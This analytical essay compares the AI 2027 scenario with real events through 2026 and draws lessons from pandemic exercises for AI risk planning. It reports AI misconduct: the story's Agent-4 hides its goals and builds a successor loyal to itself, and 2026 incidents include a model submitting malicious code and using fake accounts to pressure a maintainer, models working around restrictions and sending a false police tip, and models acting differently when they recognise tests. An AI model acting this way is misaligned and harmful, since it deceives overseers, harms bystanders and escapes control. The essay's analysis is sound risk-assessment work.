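Kokotajlo, Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland and two colleagues published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each AI model to help build the next. *AI 2027* gives figures for computing power, revenue and the speed of research, which makes much of the story easier to check than most scenarios.

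| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2025 | AI agents appear, but are unreliable. OpenBrain builds enormous data centres |
| 2026 | A model called Agent-1 speeds up OpenBrain's research. China brings its leading developers into one national effort. AI starts to replace junior programmers |
| Early 2027 | China steals Agent-2. OpenBrain soon has AI that programs better than the best humans |
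| Mid-2027 | Human researchers at OpenBrain contribute very little |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, and secretly pursues its own goals |
| October 2027 | A leak reveals the danger, and a committee from the company and the government has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4 |

The central step is AI research that speeds itself up. Inference Magazine's review *AI 2027* describes hundreds of thousands of copies of an automated researcher, each working many times faster than a person. If those copies make AI research go four times as fast, a year of progress takes three months and produces a better researcher, which speeds up the next stage. The reviewer accepted that something like this could happen, but not that it would happen so quickly. Extra researchers help less if they must all wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

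The story has two endings. In the first, the committee fears losing its lead over China and keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. The successor wins people's trust and makes a deal with China's AI, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with engineered diseases. In the second, the committee slows down, brings in outside researchers and replaces Agent-4 with models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives and prospers, although a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

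The two endings follow the same story up to October 2027, so even if events matched it perfectly until then, this would not show which ending was more likely.

### Which year the authors expected

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the story as something like their mode, the single most likely course of events. The authors' medians, the dates by which each thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035, later than the title suggests. They first said this in a footnote and later moved it to the foreword to make it clearer.

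The most likely year for AGI to arrive can be well before the median. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, a 10% chance in each year from 2028 to 2031, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030, when the total reaches 50%.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expected people to look back on the AI 2027 scenario as too fast. It argued that real events will include surprises, and that those that slow AI down, such as strict regulation or a collapse of civilisation, can have much larger effects than those that speed it up. Leaving out every surprise makes the story unrealistically smooth, but adding any particular one would make it less likely.

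This is a good defence of the authors' honesty, but it also shows how a scenario can mislead, because most readers remember a story with a year in its title better than a median in a foreword.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, have since moved their own dates later overall. In February 2026 they wrote that their timelines had lengthened during 2025. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, with superintelligence about a year later. Lifland's was in the early 2030s, with superintelligence about two years later. In January the AI Futures Project had published a post to correct misunderstandings about how the forecasts had changed.

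### The dispute over the timeline model

AI 2027 supported its dates with a mathematical model, which a physicist writing as titotal criticised in detail in June 2025. One version of the model starts from the "time horizon" of AI systems. This is the length of the software tasks that an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The research group METR had found that the time horizon was doubling at a fairly regular rate, and the model extended this trend until AI could replace expert programmers.

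The dispute was mainly about the shape of the curve. On an ordinary exponential curve, every doubling takes the same time. The forecast gave a large share of the probability to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. An infinite number of these doublings would take only 45 months in total (4.5 ÷ 0.1).

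On that curve the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or 15 seconds. Titotal objected that the model's answer depends so little on what AI can do today that it comes from the assumed curve, not the data. There were few measurements, and several curves fitted them. Titotal also showed that a graph the authors had shared publicly did not match their model.

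Lifland accepted that the graph was wrong and corrected other errors, but defended the faster curve. He argued that an AI that can do everything a human can do should manage tasks of any length, so its time horizon must become infinite at some point. Because an ordinary exponential curve never reaches infinity, he reasoned, growth has to speed up eventually.

That reply justifies including a faster curve, but not the 10% figure or the assumption that the speedup has already begun. Going from 15-minute tasks to tasks that take a 2,000-hour working year requires 13 doublings. These take almost five years at a constant 4.5 months each, but less than three on the faster curve. The date therefore depended largely on the authors' judgement, and the model made it look more precise than it was. They published a substantially revised model in December 2025.

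### How the authors graded 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025. For each numerical prediction they estimated a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted and 0.5 means that they moved half as fast.

| Measure | In the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenBrain's yearly revenue, compared with OpenAI's | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
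| Date the leading company was worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Growth of computing power | Rapid | Mostly on pace, but probably no much larger training run |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Growing speedup | Behind pace |

The programming test had started at 72%, so the score rose by 2.5 points instead of 13. On the time horizon, progress was slightly ahead of a correctly calculated central version of the authors' model, at 1.04 times the expected pace. Anyone who relied on the faulty published graph that titotal had criticised would have thought AI was falling behind, at 0.66 times the expected pace.

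The authors estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as in the story. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, but seven of those concerned computing power, so they preferred to average the categories to keep one subject from dominating. Both methods are defensible, and the choice between them changes the grade by about 10 percentage points.

At 65% of the story's pace, its events for 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. January 2027 was 21 months after publication, and 21 ÷ 0.65 is about 32 months, which gives December 2027. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and the number of researchers, which moved the range to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

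They also judged most of their descriptions of 2025 correct. Agents appeared, struggled to find everyday users and became important in programming. But they admitted that some of these predictions were easy, and a few were already true when they published the story. They overestimated the leading company's advantage, which they had put at three to nine months and later estimated at zero to two. They had also expected no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". They listed this as only a possible counterexample because it was unclear how far users had prompted it.

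Authors who grade their own work have an interest in a good mark, but these authors published their predictions and results in a spreadsheet that others can check. They may have been too harsh in places. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project blog, the low mark for research speedup came partly from an overestimate of where AI had stood in early 2025, not from slow progress during the year. In March 2026 a reader posted a chatbot's updated estimate of the overall pace, which was 70% with a range of 60 to 80%, but this was the chatbot's opinion rather than a new grading.

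A more basic problem is that the pace measures only speed. Calculating it requires assuming that real events are following the scenario's course, faster or slower, so it can't show whether they are diverging from that course.

### The story's 2026 and the real one

The events of 2026 are a better test because more of them depended on governments, companies and voters. The next table compares the story's version of the year with actual events up to early December.

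| Subject | The story's 2026 | The real 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the leading company | $55 billion a year | OpenAI and Anthropic together at a rate of $100 billion by July |
| Software tasks AI completes 80% of the time | About three working weeks by December | Three hours in April |
| AI in China | Leading developers join one national effort | They remain separate companies |
| American government | Little formal oversight | A voluntary accord in September |
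| Public hostility | A protest in Washington, mainly about jobs | Local votes against data centres |
| AI agents acting outside tests | None | Several incidents |
| Pauses in training | None | Two at OpenAI |

Revenue kept up with the story. If two companies together had reached $100 billion with five months of the year left, the larger had at least $50 billion. The time horizon looks further behind. Three working weeks is 120 hours, or 40 times the three hours that AI had reached in April. Reaching 120 hours by December would take more than five doublings in eight months, about one every six weeks.

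However, a grade based only on these measures would miss the greatest surprise of 2026. That September, OpenAI's agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The story's 2026 is mostly about software, and no AI in it solves such a problem.

The 2026 incidents with AI agents are the events of that year closest to the story's main concern. In August, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had behaved in unsanctioned ways during cyber testing. The Institute called the behaviour "novel and potentially deceptive", according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). The Institute's fuller account in October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, describes a July test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and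 created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute said no harm resulted.

Researchers then repeated the situation and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. It attacked just as often. When they asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

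Anthropic reported incidents of its own on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case, a model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (October 2026) reported that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident.

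Players in Robot Insurgency had asked for a way to identify the source of an AI attack within days. In the Philadelphia case, nobody outside the AI's developer knew for two months that an AI had sent the tip, even though the developer could examine its own records. The tip did no damage because the website marked it as spam, but the delay is a small piece of real-world evidence that the players were right to worry about attribution.

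In other respects these incidents differ from the story. Agent-4 works for months towards goals it hides from its developers. The published accounts of the 2026 incidents describe models that went too far while carrying out a task, and don't show a long-term plan. The warnings also came earlier and more openly. In *AI 2027* the public learns of the danger from a leak in October 2027, whereas in 2026 a government institute and the companies published reports.

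OpenAI also paused training, which OpenBrain does not do before the story's final decision. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Axios had reported an earlier two-week pause in some training in August. When work resumed, OpenAI kept its most advanced training off the live internet and built a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

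Two pauses of about two weeks would hardly change the dates in *AI 2027*, but they are evidence against its assumption that competition would keep the leading company from stopping at all until late 2027. They don't show what a company would do if stopping meant losing six months and its lead, which is much closer to the choice the committee faces in the story.

The American government also acted earlier than in *AI 2027*, though with much less force. In the story, the government takes a share in running OpenBrain, but only after the leak. In reality, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter described it in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) as a set of voluntary commitments. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies had agreed to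 form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Nobody can yet tell whether they will do so.

The public was hostile by late 2026, as in the story, but mainly to data centres rather than to job losses. In the story, about 10,000 people protest in Washington in late 2026, after AI starts to take jobs. In the real November elections, voters decided 41 local measures on data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Political Wire reported the results in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, problems people can see near their homes.

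The less dramatic predictions in the State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with forecasts for the next year, had come closer on this point. The report had forecast that opposition to data centres would become an American campaign issue. It did, but the publishers gave themselves only partial credit because they had also predicted an effect on the 2026 election results. The publishers have graded 69 forecasts so far, marking 33 right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. The forecasts didn't include probabilities, so this record can't show whether they were well calibrated.

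Alexander correctly predicted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that AI hacking would frighten people before AI bioterrorism did, partly because AI was improving so quickly at programming. By late 2026 the G7, the AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute were all concerned with cyberattacks or agents that misused computer systems.

Readers can therefore check the early steps of *AI 2027*, but not the catastrophe before it happens. A company's revenue, the length of the tasks AI can do and even the incidents with agents are compatible with both of the story's endings and with many other futures. An investor who expected AI to be safe and very profitable would also have predicted high revenue. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to be very confident about whether the rapid, self-driven progress in their story will begin in 2027. If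 it does, the next thing to check is whether the AI systems doing most of the research still do what their developers intend, which is much harder to measure than revenue.

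## How far the pandemic record bears on AI scenarios

Nobody can yet check the catastrophe in *AI 2027* against events, but the pandemic record shows how well another group of experts imagined a disaster. It suggests five lessons for AI: death tolls in scenarios are not estimates, experts foresee weak institutions better than the details of a threat, technology can move faster than planners expect, planners who favour one scenario neglect the others, and exercises assume that leaders will cooperate. Each lesson has some support, but all five come from a single pandemic.

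### How much evidence one pandemic provides

Suppose, with invented figures, that an exercise described 12 features of a coming pandemic and got nine right. Its designers might be good planners, who get 75% of features right, or poor ones, who get 25% right. A good planner is three times as likely as a poor one to get any given feature right, and a third as likely to get it wrong. The three misses therefore cancel three of the hits, and the remaining six hits favour the good planner by 3^6, or 729 to 1, which looks conclusive.

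But the calculation treats the features as independent. COVID-19 spread from people who felt well, which made public masks, mass testing and stay-at-home orders important. If only visibly ill people had passed the virus on, all three might have mattered much less. A planner who failed to anticipate such spread would probably miss several of its consequences too.

In statistics, n features with a correlation of r between every pair provide about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Twelve features with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 12 ÷ 6.5, or about 1.8, independent features. Scaling the evidence down in proportion leaves odds of a little under 3 to 1, slightly less than a single independent hit would give.

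The scorecard's 26 COVID-19 features therefore provide much less evidence than their number suggests, and adding more would hardly help. Studying other disasters would help more. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, compares COVID-19 with the 2007–08 financial crisis and WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack. Even a strong result for pandemic planners would be weak evidence about the people who write AI scenarios, who are mostly different people working on a different subject.

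### Severity

Event 201 and Clade X used death tolls chosen to hold an audience's attention, and both tolls were several times higher than COVID-19's. An AI scenario may end in extinction for the same reason, so readers shouldn't treat its ending as an estimate. Of the five lessons, this one is the most likely to apply to AI, because it depends on how people design scenarios, not on anything particular to viruses.

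A real AI disaster would not necessarily be milder than the scenarios. British planners put the worst case for a new disease other than influenza at 200 deaths, and Britain had about 800 times as many excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The planners had mistakenly relied on the small SARS outbreak as a guide.

A planner could make the same mistake with the AI incidents of 2026, which did little or no damage. The physicist titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, points out that AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend. Any trend line would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI, not the future systems people worry about. Britain's national risk assessment could also leave out such a risk. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), it excludes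 emerging risks that are more than two years away or that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years.

Readers cannot correct an AI scenario by a fixed factor. Dividing Event 201's death toll by six gives roughly the right answer for COVID-19, but extinction either happens or doesn't, so it cannot be scaled down that way. Readers also need to know why each part of a scenario was chosen. *AI 2027* presented its course of events as roughly the most likely one, so its early steps are closer to a forecast than Clade X's death toll was.

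### Institutions and plots

Officials in Crimson Contagion correctly found that nobody knew whether HHS or FEMA was in charge. They had worked in these institutions and could read the relevant laws, but they could not examine a virus that did not exist yet. Think Global Health argues that many American failures in 2020 were in areas preparedness specialists had stressed for two decades, including clear public communication and evidence-based policy. By the same reasoning, the RAND players' finding that the government had no plan for shutting down dangerous machines deserves more trust than the robot uprising scenario that led to it.

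The CDC's faulty test kits are the main evidence against this lesson, because they were an institutional failure that no exercise foresaw. Experts had noticed gaps in authority, money and supplies, which are visible on paper, but did not foresee that a widely trusted agency would fail at a routine task. In an AI tabletop exercise, a player can simply announce that a company has halted its model. Only a live drill would show whether the company can do so under pressure.

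Players are also likely to understand governments better than they understand AI companies. The officials in RAND Europe's exercises had to ask the fictional developer how dangerous its model was. The exercises' findings about cabinet procedure are therefore more reliable than the players' guesses about what a company would notice, admit or fix.

The plot still matters because it determines which institutions the players test. Exercise Alice revealed that there was no quarantine plan, but its small outbreak gave players no reason to consider mass testing. RAND's Robot Insurgency begins with a deadly attack that everyone can see. The exercise can show how officials would argue about a response, but not whether they would notice an AI system that caused no visible harm while it prepared an attack.

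### Fast vaccines and fast AI

Most planners expected a vaccine to arrive later than it did, and most forecasters have made the same mistake about AI progress. In both cases, experts may have underestimated what large sums of money could do once the basic science was ready. However, the first vaccine estimate given to Clade X's players was close.

The comparison adds little to what we know about AI capability, because forecasters' record on AI is direct evidence and the vaccine is only an analogy. It is more relevant to defences, because if planners were too pessimistic about pandemic vaccines, they may also be too pessimistic about remedies for dangerous AI.

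That seems reasonable for defences with a clear target and an easy test. Vaccine developers knew which protein to aim at, and they could count infections to see whether the vaccine worked. Some computer security problems are similar. WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and by that evening a researcher had stopped it by buying a domain name.

Researchers have no comparable test of whether an AI system will keep doing what its developers intend. Models that recognise a test may behave differently outside it, whereas a virus does not change its behaviour when it is being studied. The vaccine's success is therefore weak evidence that people could solve this problem quickly. Even a defence developed in record time might come too late. The vaccine took nearly 11 months, and in *AI 2027* less than a year passes between the first AI that programs better than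 the best humans and the committee's final decision.

Researchers disagree about how much time defenders would have. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect advanced AI to spread slowly through society and recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both the slow spread and the idea that strict "speed limits" hold back AI progress. COVID-19 vaccines offer some support to each side, because companies developed them far faster than usual but the doses reached poorer countries slowly.

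### One dominant scenario

British planning shows how far a single scenario can spread. Hallett found that Scotland's own risk assessment mostly swapped Scottish population figures into the British one, without properly analysing what might differ in Scotland. Between 2008 and 2019, the British assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. The government never produced this plan for the Inquiry, and Hallett was not satisfied that it had ever existed. Planners were preparing for influenza, so few people had reason to look for a SARS plan.

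The United States had a similar problem with terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues note that terrorism was the subject of 12 of the 15 national scenarios the government used in the 2000s to decide what capabilities the country needed. This skewed the resulting list.

AI planners have used more varied scenarios so far, with nine in RAND's series and five from the British government. But a race between the United States and China is central to Intelligence Rising, Two Moonshots and *AI 2027*. If AI causes great harm in some other way, officials may have practised mostly for a race.

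Mengesha and colleagues choose scenarios systematically to avoid relying on a favourite story. They cover four threats: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological harm and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each threat, they pick three yes-or-no properties. For cyberattacks, these are whether someone intends the harm, whether only a few people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The three properties give eight combinations, and the team looks for a scenario that fits each one.

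They then ask what a government would need to be able to do in each scenario, whether it could do so in time without preparation, and whether anything else would work instead. In a pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule for setting priorities. Containing AI systems already in use ranked higher under the one exception, a rule that counted only measures able to stop the crisis.

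The pilot is too small to support firm conclusions, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. "Mobilising institutions" is also so broad that it would help in almost any emergency. The team's more specific advice is for governments to choose a lead institution in advance for each kind of AI crisis. This would address the confusion between HHS and FEMA that Crimson Contagion exposed.

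The method also implicitly favours some futures. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that, because they assign no probabilities, every scenario counts equally and whoever compiles the list decides what matters most. A varied list protects against one kind of mistake, but officials with limited money still have to judge which dangers deserve more of it.

### Leaders who cooperate

Before 2020, no exercise with players had fully explored what happens when a government sidelines its own health agency. AI exercises already include more conflict. Teams in Intelligence Rising compete with each other, and the officials who had to deal with FlowGPT worked for a government that had promoted it.

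Most AI exercises still assume that leaders take the crisis seriously. RAND's players begin as National Security Council members meeting about an attack, so someone has already decided that the attack deserves their attention. A designer could start earlier, with officials trying to persuade a president who thinks the danger is exaggerated or fears that acting would help a foreign competitor.

In the SPARS scenario, Americans judge medicines by which politicians recommend them. This happened during COVID-19, but with the parties reversed. An AI exercise could include party politics without having to predict it by running twice, with a different party opposed to restrictions each time. Findings that appear in both versions would be more useful than a guess about which party will take which side.

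### How societies respond to warnings

In 2020 Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, asked whether gradual progress would give governments time to deal with advanced AI. Her post, *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, uses researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. People would then see AI change the world before it became most dangerous, so they could learn from earlier systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem was serious.

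Krakovna argued that COVID-19 had offered all three opportunities and that most governments wasted them. They had dealt with SARS but failed to apply its lessons to a virus with different properties. Western countries had at least a month of warning while the disease spread in China, but most did not use it to build up protective equipment and testing. In March, people were still dismissing the virus as no worse than flu. She concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve.

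Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI safety research, replied that most governments had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough for AI if they had years to respond. He also argued that people can prevent a dangerous AI system from being built but can't stop new diseases from appearing. He expected the causes of dangerous behaviour to change little as AI became more capable, so people could learn from early failures. Another commenter was surprised that anyone expected fewer new problems from AI than from a pandemic, and Shah conceded that governments had failed at familiar problems in 2020 too.

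Shah's point about time is his strongest, but it depends on people recognising when the time to respond has begun. In January 2020, doctors could count patients in Wuhan, whereas people may disagree for years about whether a strange AI incident is a warning. Wei Dai, another commenter, expected AI risk to become politicised and thought a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to obstruct a response.

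Krakovna later found some hope in governments' response to the Omicron variant, which she thought was generally faster than their response to the original virus. This suggests that institutions improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one. But she also noted that Britain had delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant, partly to avoid "cancelling" Christmas.

Sammy Martin took a more hopeful view in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* (risks to humanity's existence) in June 2020. Martin looked back at predictions from February and March, many of which were far too pessimistic. One writer had expected 190 to 760 million deaths. British behavioural scientists had doubted that people would obey a strict lockdown. Tara Sell, one of the leaders of Event 201, said she had not had much faith that stay-at-home orders were possible in the United States.

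Martin concluded that people plan badly but react strongly once danger is close. He compared this to a control system, like a thermostat. People stay at home when cases rise and go out again when cases fall, so the number of others each infected person infects stays near one. Some of the early pessimism came instead from initial data that greatly overstated how many patients would need a hospital. But the later finding that Americans changed their behaviour for longer than planners expected supports his main claim.

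The reaction has to come in time to work. Martin thought the same late response would have worked perfectly against a virus with an R0 of 1.5 to 2 but been clearly inadequate against one with an R0 of 8. In his AI scenario, people ignore a series of small disasters and then suddenly ban or restrict AI development, either just before the crisis or just too late.

One commenter objected that people stayed at home largely to protect themselves. A person who avoids crowds is safer whatever everyone else does, but an AI company that stops work alone may lose to its competitors. This is a serious problem for Martin's argument. American voters' behaviour in 2026 fits the objection, since they acted against data centres that threatened their own electricity bills, water and air. OpenAI's two pauses in training are some evidence for his argument, though each lasted only about two weeks.

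A strong reaction may also have little lasting effect. Chatham House argues that crises produce lasting international rules when they harm the major powers equally, have a clear cause, fall within the scope of existing institutions and involve trusted experts. The 2007–08 financial crisis met these conditions, but COVID-19 did not, because governments argued over its origin, experts became political targets and the WHO could not enforce anything. An AI crisis might well resemble COVID-19 in this respect, since RAND's players could not tell who had attacked them.

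AI exercises may not be enough to make governments prepare. Stephen Morrison of CSIS told Scientific American that he now questioned whether simulations alone could make politicians pay for preparedness, or whether people had to live through an epidemic first. Mengesha (2026), in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, argues that AI governance has to build the ability to coordinate before the kind of shock that usually creates it. If both are right, governments would have to prepare for AI before a crisis, which they rarely did for pandemics.

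### Whether AI catastrophe can have a probability

A pandemic planner can at least start from past outbreaks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the risk of extinction from AI. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

Forecasters can estimate a risk by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, or by using a reliable theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from a huge asteroid because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No past event, including animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, is similar enough to show whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. There is also no reliable theory of the technical progress and political decisions that AI depends on.

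That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good record on ordinary questions can't show that a forecaster is skilled at judging very rare events. A forecaster who knows every true probability but never goes below 1% would greatly exaggerate every one-in-a-million risk. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the Brier score would require about a trillion forecasts to reliably distinguish this forecaster from one who always gives the true probability, and that another common scoring rule would require about 100 million.

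They also suspect that estimates run too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to join the groups that make them. They object to governments using numbers that no one can justify as the basis for AI restrictions that heavily burden some people, but they don't object to forecasts of AI milestones, which people can check.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends the use of probabilities. She argues that everyone makes claims about the future and that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible". Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February, while commentators were still confidently denying that it would. Russia invaded on 24 February.

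The example shows that numbers can help without a perfect precedent, but it doesn't answer the point about rare events, because wars are much more common than extinctions and this question had an answer within months. Hickman's other argument is more useful for AI. Two people who disagree widely about extinction can still say in advance how much a major AI-enabled cyberattack would change their minds, which shows what they really disagree about.

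Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay objected that nobody can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked whether policies should also help if it is high. The question is fair, because uncertainty about a danger is no reason to assume it is small.

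Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests reporting the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side and at most four have a star. Someone asked for a single probability might say one in three, based on the visible sides, which would hide how much they don't know.

By Lohn's method, a 25% estimate of extinction could come from someone who is 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. It could also come from someone with 0.1% certainty that it will, 0.3% certainty that it won't, and no idea about the rest. A minister ought to know which of these an adviser means. But the method doesn't create new evidence, and the extra numbers would still come from personal judgement.

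### Where the comparison breaks down

*Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance*, by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, examines which lessons of the pandemic would apply to other global catastrophes. The researchers expect the most useful ones to concern governance, communication and preparedness, and they see little relevance to AI in lessons about masks or viral spread. This fits the record of the pandemic exercises, whose best findings were about institutions.

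The researchers also point out that the world was, at least in principle, better prepared for pandemics than for most other global catastrophes. It had the WHO, national health agencies, laboratories and long experience with vaccines. The poor response despite all this is a bad sign for AI, where governments have far less to build on. But the British case shows that preparation can do harm if it commits officials to the wrong plan, and AI planners have had less time to become attached to a plan.

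Pandemic planners could also calculate roughly how a virus would spread, because they knew how similar diseases behaved. Designers of AI exercises have to rely on dice or a facilitator's judgement.

An AI system might also act strategically. A virus can evolve to escape immunity, but it can't study a government's plan and work around it. Publishing the weaknesses found in a pandemic exercise therefore carries little risk unless a human attacker reads them. An advanced AI system could exploit published weaknesses itself, and a response that worked in a drill might fail against one that knew about the drill.

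The last difference is that predictions about AI can change the AI that people build. A pandemic forecast can change how people behave during an outbreak, but it can't make a natural virus appear sooner. Officials who believe China is about to reach AGI may spend heavily on American AI and bring the danger closer, while officials who think a catastrophe is likely may slow development down.

This makes it hard even to define the risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor observed that scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because people create the danger and companies try to make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of product development. If *AI 2027* helped persuade governments to slow AI development, its dates would be wrong, and readers couldn't tell from the error alone whether it had been a bad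 forecast or a useful warning.
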